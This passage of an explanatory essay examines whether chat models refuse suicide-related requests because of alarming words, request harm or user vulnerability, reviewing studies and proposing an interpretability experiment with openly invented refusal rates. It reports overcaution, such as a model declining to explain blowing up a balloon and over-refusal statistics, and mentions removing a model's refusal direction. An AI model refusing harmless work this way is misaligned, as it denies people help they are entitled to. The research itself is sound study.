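| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5 | 62.8 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 35.0 | 20.3 | 10.5 |

The hint reduced harmful replies in seven of the eight models, but it also reduced appropriate replies in six. The models seem to have become more cautious without becoming more helpful.

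The test scored the models' replies, not their understanding, so it does not quite support Li, Yang and colleagues' conclusion that most models struggle to detect implied suicidal thoughts. A model could recognise the danger, reply warmly and still fail because it did not suggest talking to anyone. A model could also score well without detecting the danger, by sending everyone to a counsellor, because DeepSuiMind contains no matched messages from people who have similar troubles but no suicidal thoughts. All eight models tested are also well behind current ones.

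### Clear, benign and ambiguous messages

Anthropic has published results for its own models on three kinds of message about suicide and self-harm. Some involve clear risk, such as a user in crisis who asks about methods. Others are benign, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Ambiguous messages include fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic ran the tests without the system prompt that Claude normally receives in the company's app. It also tested longer conversations in which the user reveals more over time.

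| Model | Appropriate replies, clear risk (%) | Refusals of benign requests (%) | Appropriate replies, longer conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 0.075 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 0.075 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3 | 0 | not reported |

These figures date from late 2025, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The near-zero refusal rates for benign requests are good evidence against a crude version of the word view. If a mention of suicide were enough to trigger refusal, the models should have refused many questions about preventing it.

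Anthropic gave no score for ambiguous messages, which would be the most relevant result for the bridge question. The closest results are for longer conversations, where Claude scored clearly lower than on single messages with obvious risk. Part of the gap may come from stricter grading, because in longer conversations Claude also had to ask clarifying questions where needed and offer resources without being overbearing.

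### Neither refusal nor compliance

The scoring rule for the bridge question would have counted "I can't help with that" as a complete success, but that reply could be bad for a person in crisis because it can end the conversation before the model asks about suicide. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research showing that asking people about suicide does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

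A good reply to the fifteen-year-old who hasn't eaten since Sunday would probably start with the missed meals. It might ask what has been happening, explain that figures for healthy adults don't apply to a teenager who is already fasting, and suggest telling a doctor or a trusted adult. Labeling this reply only as a refusal or an answer would leave out most of what matters, whether or not it gave a number of days.

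Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify models' replies more finely in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and coded each reply on three levels: whether it did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it did not, and how it expressed the refusal. About 39 per cent of refusals were "executed alternatives", which withhold what the user asked for but provide other substantive help.

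Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm contained more empathy and apologies than refusals on any other group of topics, but about 40 per cent of them still presented the request as wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that this could deepen the shame that many suicidal people already feel.

A gentler tone is weak evidence that a model represents the user as at risk, because the topic alone could prompt it. Models also expressed concern for users who wanted to hurt other people. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional to anyone having thoughts of harming others.

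The study also found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 did so in at most 4 per cent. Any method that detects refusals mainly by searching for "I'm sorry" would therefore work badly on the newer models.

Reducing refusal does not make the replies safe either. Goel and colleagues checked replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts for 29 possible problems, including inattention, stigma and false information. Removing the refusal direction raised the share of replies with at least one problem from 45 to 71 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 48 to 72 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Their clinical protocol significantly lowered this share in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. With the protocol in place, restoring the refusal signal made Phi refuse more often again, but only 4 per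 cent of its replies had a problem. How often a model refuses is therefore partly separate from how well it supports the user.

### Safeguards outside the model

A chatbot's behaviour may come from systems other than the chat model. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a separate classifier, a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. When the classifier detects them, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. Other classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. The fifteen-year-old could therefore lose access to Claude.ai even if Claude had no representation of their age.

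Such safeguards are common. According to *Beyond the Flag* (2026), applications that handle suicide-related content rely mainly on moderation services from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Since January 2026, a California law has also required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts and to refer users who express them to crisis services. A referral in one of these products may come from a filter the operator installed to comply with the law.

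Safety filters can still block requests sent through a programming interface instead of an app. They blocked about 2 per cent of the requests that Li, Wang and colleagues sent this way. The researchers rightly excluded those cases, because such a block is not evidence about what triggers refusal inside the model. The commercial therapy chatbots in the bridge test are weak evidence for the same reason. Moore and colleagues could not see or control the instructions and filters around those chatbots, whereas they ran two of the Llama models on their own machines.

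### Recognising a risk without acting on it

A model may also identify a risk when asked about it but ignore it in an ordinary reply. Even if GPT-4o agreed in a separate chat that the bridge question was worrying, it might not have recognized this before listing the bridges.

Even telling a model about the danger does not reliably improve its replies. When Goel and colleagues added their suicide-related labels to the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one problem rose significantly in four of eight models and did not fall significantly in any. In GPT-4o mini, it rose from 39 to 57 per cent. On posts from X, a self-harm label clearly changed Gemma-3-27B's replies but did not make them safer. Inattentive replies fell from 12 to 6 per cent, but replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services, rose from 14 to 63 per cent.

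A list of bridges is therefore weak evidence that a model has no representation of the user's vulnerability. The model may have failed to connect the job loss with the question, connected them without this affecting its answer, or treated a referral followed by the list as an acceptable compromise. The last possibility would fit GPT-4o's reply. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to examine the model's activations as it reads the bridge question, before anyone asks it about risk.

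## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Studies so far have mostly varied a word, the harm in a request, or the description of the user, one at a time. A better experiment would keep the literal request fixed, vary an alarming word and the risk to the user independently, and then change the model's activations to find out how the risk affects the reply. No published study appears to have done all three.

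### Four versions of one message

Every message ends with the question "How long can a healthy adult go without food?" and only the opening changes. All the refusal rates for this experiment are invented.

| Implied risk | Alarming word | Opening | Invented refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Absent | I'm fifteen and passing time before class. I haven't eaten meat since Sunday. | 4 |
| Low | Present | I'm fifteen and killing time before class. I haven't eaten meat since Sunday. | 24 |
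| High | Absent | I'm fifteen and passing time before class. I haven't eaten anything since Sunday. | 10 |
| High | Present | I'm fifteen and killing time before class. I haven't eaten anything since Sunday. | 46 |

The four openings have the same number of words and the same flat tone. "Killing time" means the same as "passing time", so the alarming word fits naturally into the sentence. This avoids the risk that a model will read words added to the end of a prompt as part of the request. Before running the model, experimenters should still have human raters confirm that "killing" changes neither the request nor the apparent danger.

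The experiment needs hundreds of requests, each in four versions, and several ways of conveying the risk. One family of messages might mention missed meals, another doubled medication and a third nights without sleep. The researchers should reserve some whole families and some of the alarming words only for testing. Otherwise a method could succeed by associating the phrase "haven't eaten anything" with refusal.

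The average effect of each factor is the mean of its effects at the two levels of the other:

$$\text{word effect} = \frac{(24-4)+(46-10)}{2} = 28, \qquad \text{risk effect} = \frac{(10-4)+(46-24)}{2} = 14$$

The interaction is the extra effect that the word has when the risk is high:

$$\text{interaction} = (46-10)-(24-4) = 16$$

The word multiplies the odds of refusal by about 7.6 when the risk is low and 7.7 when it is high, so there is almost no interaction on the odds scale. If the word and the risk each pushed the model separately toward the same threshold, they would produce this pattern, because a push changes the refusal rate most when the model is already close to refusing. The 16 points are therefore not necessarily evidence that the model combines the two in some special way.

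The sizes of the two effects also depend on the words and situations tested. With a milder word than "killing" or a longer fast, risk could have the larger effect, so effects of 28 and 14 would not show that words matter twice as much as risk.

### What each view predicts

| | Low risk, no word (%) | Low risk, word (%) | High risk, no word (%) | High risk, word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure word view | 4 | 24 | 4 | 24 |
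| Pure harm view | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Pure user view | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Invented result | 4 | 24 | 10 | 46 |

The hypothetical result would rule out the pure forms of all three views. A modified harm view could still explain it if the word "killing" falsely raises the model's estimate of harm. A modified word view could also explain it if phrases about missed meals have become linked to refusal. That explanation becomes less plausible if the risk effect is similar across many kinds of wording.

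The harm view and the user view predict the same refusal rates here. They differ over what the model represents, so the rest of the experiment has to examine its internal representations.

### Finding a component to test

The researchers give the model the same high-risk and low-risk openings, but end each message with "When is the next train?" Answering this question is harmless whoever asks, which helps to isolate the effect of the user's state. The average difference between the high-risk and low-risk activations just before the reply is the candidate vulnerability component. For comparison, the researchers compute a second component in the same way from the question about food. This second component could reflect either the user's state or the harm in answering.

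They should choose both components without looking at refusal, since selecting for an effect on refusal could simply recover the refusal direction.

### Swapping in a value from the twin

The next step is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the value it takes on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it stores the sum of the first two at some location. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the contents of that location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the network is not using that location for the sum, even if a probe can read the sum there.

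*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a generalisation to information spread over many neurons, which is the form this experiment needs. With $\hat{v}$ as the vulnerability component scaled to length one, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{high}} + \big((h_{\text{low}} - h_{\text{high}})\cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v}$$

If $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$, the high-risk message gives $(5, 2)$ and its low-risk twin gives $(1, 3)$, then $h' = (1, 2)$. The model continues from a state in which only the candidate component has its low-risk value, while the text it has read still describes a fifteen-year-old who hasn't eaten.

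Suppose the swap lowers refusal of the high-risk messages with the alarming word from 46 to 38 per cent, while a replacement along random directions, scaled to disturb the model about as much, lowers it to 45 per cent. Then 7 points of the drop are specific to the component. With the alarming word present, high risk raised refusal by 22 points (from 24 to 46 per cent), so the component accounts for about a third of the risk effect.

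### How much of the effect goes through the component

Dividing an effect in this way is called mediation analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The drug affects patients' health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

They applied the idea to gender bias in language models. In one example, the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" after "The nurse said that" was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1, and this change in the ratio is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect through a component, they kept the original sentence but gave the component the value it would have had after the edit. To measure the direct effect, they edited the sentence but held the component at its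 original value.

For the refusal experiment, let $R(t, c)$ be the refusal rate when the text has risk $t$ and the component has the value it would take at risk $c$. With the alarming word present throughout,

$$\underbrace{R(H,H)-R(L,L)}_{46-24\,=\,22} = \underbrace{R(H,H)-R(H,L)}_{46-38\,=\,8} + \underbrace{R(H,L)-R(L,L)}_{38-24\,=\,14}$$

The 8 points pass through the component, before subtracting the 1 point that random replacement also produces. The other 14 take different routes.

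The researchers should also run the swap in reverse, putting the high-risk value into the low-risk message. If that raises refusal from 24 to only 28 per cent, the component's effect depends on the rest of the model's state, and neither 8 nor 4 percentage points can be taken as the size of that effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate of an indirect effect also includes such interactions with other components. The interactions grow with the distance between the original activations and the replacements, which is another reason to use twins that differ in a single word.

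### Removing the information altogether

Concept erasure tries to make the user's risk unreadable, rather than changing its value as the swap does, and checks whether the model can still respond to it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT, an early language model, could still predict words, which it had done with about 94 per cent accuracy before any removal.

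| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92 | 264 | 62 | 90 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 36 | 94 | 94 |
| Grammatical role | 76 | 738 | 7 | 12 |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. It made no measurable use of where phrases begin, at least at that point in the network, although a probe could detect this well. In the last row, removing 738 directions badly damaged the model's performance whether or not they had anything to do with grammar, so most of that damage is weak evidence that BERT used the property.

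*LEACE* (2023) reduces this problem with a method that erases everything a linear classifier could use while changing the activations as little as possible. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. With two classes, high and low risk, the method has to remove only one direction. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B with this method raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A less precise method that also removes all the linear information raised it to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important.

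In the refusal experiment, the researchers would linearly erase risk from the model's representations of both the high-risk and low-risk messages, then compare the gap in refusal with the original 22 points. A smaller gap would support the result of the swap. An unchanged gap would be harder to interpret because the model's later layers are nonlinear, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover a concept after linear erasure.

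### How many prompts the experiment needs

An 8-point change sounds large, but refusal rates near 50 per cent are noisy. For two separate groups of prompts with refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change (the power) at 80 per cent. With $p_1 = 0.46$ and $p_2 = 0.38$, $n$ is $7.84 \times 0.484 / 0.0064$, or about 593. The experiment therefore needs about 600 prompts per arm (one condition, such as "component replaced"). *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the same kind of approximation.

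The most important comparison is with the random replacement, 38 against 45 per cent. Detecting that 7-point difference takes about 770 prompts per arm. With 600 per arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 12.6 points, so the component could account for anywhere from 7 to 57 per cent of the risk effect, even if that effect were exactly 22 points.

Using the same prompts in every arm helps, because differences between prompts then largely cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of such a paired comparison:

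$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes in two arms roughly halves the number of prompts needed. Related prompts increase it. If the 600 prompts come from 20 families of 30, and the changes in refusal within a family correlate at 0.05, they provide about as much information as 245 unrelated prompts ($600 / (1 + 29 \times 0.05)$). Adding families would therefore help more than adding paraphrases within each family.

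### A component that also carries wording

The largest threat to the result is that the vulnerability component may also carry information about phrasing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, removing one shrinks the other to a length of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With a similarity of 0.6, erasing vulnerability would also shorten a direction for, say, blunt phrasing by a fifth, so a fall in refusal could come from either change.

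Testing on unseen families reduces this risk, as does checking that the component outperforms a classifier trained on the text alone. A more direct control is to swap the component between two high-risk messages that describe the same danger in different words. The swap should barely change the refusal rate. If the rate falls by several points, the component encodes information about wording that affects refusal.

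As another check on erasure, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the erased property as a separate input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech. It reached only 74 per cent for grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles had also removed other useful information.

### States the model would not normally reach

Swapping activations can create a combination that no real message produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. If the normal activations are all the points within a distance of 1 from the centre, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both normal, but combining the first number of $(1, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference,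 but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a pathway can produce what looks like a discovery. Suppose the first of two numbers tracks risk but influences nothing, and the second drives refusal but is the same for both messages. The high-risk message gives $(2, 0)$ and its twin gives $(0, 0)$. Replacing the high-risk message's component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ with its twin's turns $(2, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$. This lowers the second number, so refusal falls, although the model never used risk to decide whether to refuse.

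Discarding swaps that move the activations far from normal doesn't work well as a precaution. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models so that they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. A better test was to hold later neurons within the ranges they show on ordinary text and check whether the effect survived. This test still worked poorly when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

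The test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 per cent of successes in one deliberately restricted search for a component that controls subject–verb agreement. The problem is therefore probably rare in some models and common enough in others to need checking.

Liu and Chen also found that training components to change the output tends to select the hidden pathways, which is another reason to compute the vulnerability component without reference to refusal. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) add a simple check, which compares the effect of replacing a component with the effect of replacing the model's entire state at the same token and layer. On one benchmark, replacing components trained with a popular method typically scored two to three times as high as replacing the whole state.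 They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. They attribute most of the excess to training that rewards a larger effect.

In the refusal experiment, replacing the whole state might lower refusal from 46 to 30 per cent. The component's 8 points would then be half of that site's 16-point effect, a ratio similar to the one Reblitz-Richardson used for moral content. A component that lowered refusal by 20 points would be suspect, because its effect would exceed that of replacing the whole state.

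### Backup pathways

A small effect can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate for the part removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such compensation across model families when they removed single attention heads. It was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

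In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this compensation is already present before any intervention. They studied four chat models judging statements true or false, and gradually weakened the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. Of 81 later components, 52 normally opposed the verdict, and their opposition shrank in proportion to the weakened signal. If refusal has similar opposing components, the measured 7 points would be the effect of losing the vulnerability signal minus the effect of the reduced opposition. Swapping in a quarter, a half and all of the low-risk value would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only past some point.

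Another component may also be able to substitute for the signal. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that changing one site at a time generally cannot reveal an interaction between two sites. The researchers should therefore also compute a component for the alarming word, using the crossed differencing that Zhang and colleagues used. They should then swap each component alone and both together. If the separate swaps lower refusal by 8 and 15 points but the joint swap lowers it by 35, each component was partly substituting for the other.

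### Counting non-answers

The refusal rates in this example count only explicit refusals. Researchers should count other non-answers separately, and should have a judge read every reply because matching stock phrases miscounts refusals. In Jordan's screen of public benchmarks, phrase matching overcounted refusals by GPT-5 mini (32.8 per cent, against 20.9 per cent found by judges) because that model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5 (7.0 per cent, against 11.5 per cent) because that model worded its refusals conversationally.

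The 8-point fall means that 48 of 600 prompts no longer get an explicit refusal. If 40 of them now get only reassurance, the component mainly affects how the model declines. Counting these non-answers as refusals would hide this, since the combined rate would barely change. Ignoring non-answers would make the model look far more helpful than it had become. Non-answers also need their own four-way comparison, because a model may respond with vague sympathy when it detects a user at risk but refuse a suspicious request outright.

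### What each outcome would permit

| Outcome on unseen families of wording | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The word changes refusal and the risk does not | Wording affects refusal. The model may still represent the risk without acting on it. |
| The risk changes refusal in some families but not in others | Learned phrases are a likely cause. |
| The risk changes refusal consistently | The model responds to the situation. The harm and user views both survive. |
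| Swapping the component from the train messages lowers refusal more than random swaps do | A representation of the user's state is a partial cause of refusal, provided that the wording controls hold. |
| Only the component from the food messages lowers refusal | The model estimates harm in the request, or works out the user's state only when a question makes it relevant. |
| Neither component has an effect, but replacing the whole state does | That site carries the effect of risk, but the two components missed it. |
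| Replacing the whole state has no effect | The risk acts elsewhere in the model, or a backup compensates. The result does not count against either view. |
| A component has a larger effect than the whole state | The excess may come from how the researchers chose the component, so its size is not evidence of importance. |
| Explicit refusals fall and other non-answers rise by as much | The component changes how the model declines, not whether it helps. |

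## What each explanation means for robustness

A chat model can fail by refusing or sidestepping harmless requests, or by giving harmful answers. The trigger for refusal largely determines which requests the model handles badly. Real models probably respond to a mixture of words, harm and the user, so explanations that rely on only one of these are simplifications, but each implies a different pattern of mistakes.

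### If refusal depends on words

A model that relies on alarming words refuses harmless requests that contain them. In an example from Kim and Kim, a version of Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution when handling balloons. Such a model would also miss danger that is stated in ordinary words, as in the message from the fifteen-year-old who hasn't eaten since Sunday, or only implied, as in the bridge question.

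Common Sense Media (2025), a group that reviews technology for families, found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit content about suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Reliance on explicit words would produce this result, but so would a decision by developers to work on suicide first.

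Mistakes of this kind are easy to find, because a tester can change one word and compare the replies. They are harder to correct word by word. Experiments with refusal triggers showed that ordinary phrases can also become linked to refusal, so developers couldn't list all the problem words in advance. The same weakness affects harmful requests, which can be reworded without becoming less harmful.

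### If refusal depends on the harm in the request

A model that estimates harm should treat two wordings of the same request alike if it understands both. This has not yet been established. Latent Guard, a simple method for reading a harm estimate from a model's activations, missed most of the reworded harmful requests in one comparison.

Even with a perfect estimate, a model that ignores who is asking would give people at risk the same reply as everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people ask how long a healthy adult can go without food, and 100 of them are at risk. The answer does 50 units of harm to each person at risk and is worth 1 unit to each of the others. Answering everyone then produces a net benefit of 9,900 − 5,000 = 4,900 units, and refusing everyone produces none. A model that judges only the question should therefore answer it, including for the 100 people it may hurt. If the harm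 were 100 units each, the model should refuse everyone, including the 9,900 for whom the answer is harmless.

### If refusal depends on the user

A model that could pick out the 100 people at risk could respond to their situation and still answer everyone else. But it would have to rely on what users tell it, and it can't check whether someone is fifteen, ill or a nurse. People can claim to be older or better qualified than they are, and those at risk may not say so.

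One partial remedy is to require more evidence for claims that relax safeguards than for claims that tighten them. A false claim to be vulnerable mostly disadvantages the person who makes it, whereas a false claim to be a healthy adult can remove a protection. The drawback is that honest adults and professionals sometimes have to prove who they are.

The studies of unequal refusal by user group suggest that the model's mistakes may also fall more heavily on some groups. These mistakes are hard for users to notice, because someone who gets a vague, polite non-answer doesn't see the full answer another person got to the same question. If people find that mentioning an illness gets them worse answers, they may stop mentioning it, which would leave the model with less information about the users it is supposed to protect.

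Memory that persists between conversations raises privacy questions. A remark about suicidal thoughts in March could still affect a model's answers in November, after the person has recovered or forgotten making it. A reply that refers to the remark could also reveal it to someone else who uses the account. Users would need a way to see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them. Developers can offer this for a written profile, but it is much harder to do for activations that the model recomputes from old messages.

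### Training on reasons without a refusal statement

To make refusal depend on a particular cue, developers need training examples in which an easier cue doesn't predict the right reply. Kim and Kim tested how the form of the training replies affects which cue refusal depends on. They split each refusal in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that followed it. They then trained four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests.

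Models trained on reasons alone still withheld dangerous help. When asked how to blow up a house, one called it "highly illegal and dangerous" and gave no instructions. The table shows how training on different replies affected Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless questions come from XSTest and the harmful ones from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless questions answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
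|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 4 |
| Refusal statement only | 48 | 2 |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements, then reasons | 55 | 2 |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 60 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 6 |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80 | 5 |

The other three models showed the same gap. They answered 65 to 75 per cent of the harmless questions after training on reasons alone, and 37 to 49 per cent after training on reasons preceded by a refusal statement. Training on a single sentence of reasons, about as long as a refusal statement, also led to far fewer false refusals than training on the statement, so the length of the replies doesn't explain the gap. The gap persisted in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

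Leaving out the statement may make Llama slightly less safe. It answered 6 per cent of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training on reasons alone, compared with 2 per cent after training on both the reasons and the statement. With GPT-5.1 as a second judge, the figures were 2 and 0 per cent. On four benchmarks of jailbreak-style requests, the average rates were 20 and 21 per cent, so there was no loss of safety on those.

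The opening "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as a refusal statement, although it contains no refusal. Only the replies to harmful requests began with it, so it still marked those requests as a separate class. A fixed opening probably lets the model decide how to respond when it chooses its first word, and any word that was common in the harmful requests can then influence that decision. When the replies give only reasons, the model has to produce text that fits the particular request.

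Kim and Kim found some support for this. They blanked out one token at a time in harmless questions, measured the change in the model's uncertainty about its first word, and inspected the most influential tokens by hand. After training on reasons alone, these tokens carried the meaning of the question in 78 of 79 XSTest cases. After training with the refusal statement, they carried the meaning in only 7 cases and were alarming words in 48.

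In a further experiment, Kim and Kim attached refusal statements to single keywords (*drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*). They trained five versions of the model, one for each keyword, on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, only the replies to the roughly 51 requests containing that keyword began with a refusal statement, while the other replies just gave reasons. They then tested every version on 50 harmless questions per keyword.

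| Keyword in the harmless question | Answered, no refusal statements in training (%) | Answered, statements attached to another keyword (average, %) | Answered, statements attached to this keyword (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since both involve about the same number of refusal statements. Attaching the statements to a keyword lowered the answer rate on harmless questions by 6 to 16.5 points (11 on average), which is direct evidence that training can tie refusal to a word. But the effect was not entirely specific to the keyword, since the answer rate on *money* questions fell by 18 points even when the statements accompanied a different word. Each keyword had only 50 questions, so the smallest differences amount to about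 three questions.

The results suggest that developers who want refusal to depend on harm should vary how replies begin and have them name the act and its danger. They could also add helpful answers to harmless requests that use the same words as harmful ones, as Xue and colleagues did with refusal triggers.

The same approach might work for user vulnerability, but Kim and Kim did not test it. A training reply to the fifteen-year-old could mention the missed meals and explain why they make fasting dangerous. A matched example, in which the user has only gone without meat, would get an ordinary answer. If the training replies instead used a fixed sympathetic opening followed by a referral, the model could learn to give that reply in response to words such as "anxiety". Reasons written for refusing harmful requests often call the act illegal or wrong, so they would also need rewriting for someone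 in crisis.

### Why most alarms can be false

Better training would not remove errors in recognising users at risk. When few users are at risk, even an apparently accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of users at risk, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of those users it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of other users it flags). The share of alarms that are correct is

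$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 users are at risk, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. It flags 90 of the 100 users at risk and 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or 8.3 per cent, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with each of these three rates.

| Users at risk (%) | Sensitivity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | True alarms per 10,000 users | False alarms per 10,000 users | Correct alarms (%) |
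|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 990 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 990 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 | 99 | 47.6 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 900 | 50.0 |

Catching every user at risk would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would raise it to nearly half. That rate may be difficult to reach on messages that resemble those of users in crisis. The harm probes that Tsatsos tested, for example, wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

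False alarms also build up over time. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of conversations and its errors are independent, about 26 per cent of users who are not at risk will trigger at least one alarm in 30 conversations ($1 - 0.99^{30}$). Errors would probably cluster among people who often write about dark subjects, so fewer users would get false alarms, but those who did would get them repeatedly.

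A second check can reduce false alarms. If an independent detector with the same accuracy examined the 1,080 flagged users, it would keep 81 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 45 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two detectors together would miss 19 users at risk instead of 10. Two detectors that read the same messages would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

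A detector can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false, depending on what happens after an alarm. In the earlier example, answering everyone produced 4,900 units of benefit. Withholding the answer from flagged users would produce 8,910 − 500 = 8,410 units, because the detector prevents most of the damage and the 990 wrongly flagged users lose only 1 unit each. But a false alarm might harm those users more, for instance by requiring them to send in identity documents or by locking them out of their accounts. If this extra harm exceeds about 3.5 units per person, answering everyone becomes the better policy. A banner with a helpline number barely inconveniences a wrongly flagged user, so a service can display one on much weaker evidence than it would need to refuse a request or close an account.

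### Detectors already in use

Chatbot products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways (Partnership on AI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of their detectors, but the descriptions don't mention reading the chat model's activations. These detectors seem to work alongside the model.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a separate model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the age of the account, the usual times of activity and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter settings, which reduce exposure to content such as depictions of self-harm and the promotion of unhealthy dieting.

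OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may consider the general topics a user discusses. The system can also place an account in the teen category even if the user gave an adult date of birth. Users can see their age category and object to the use of their data. Adults misclassified as teens can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document through another company, Persona. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the date of birth or an age estimate.

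Since August 2026, accounts in the teen category have received ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a different model. So if ChatGPT withheld an answer from the fifteen-year-old, an account setting might be the reason, even if the question alone would not have made the model refuse.

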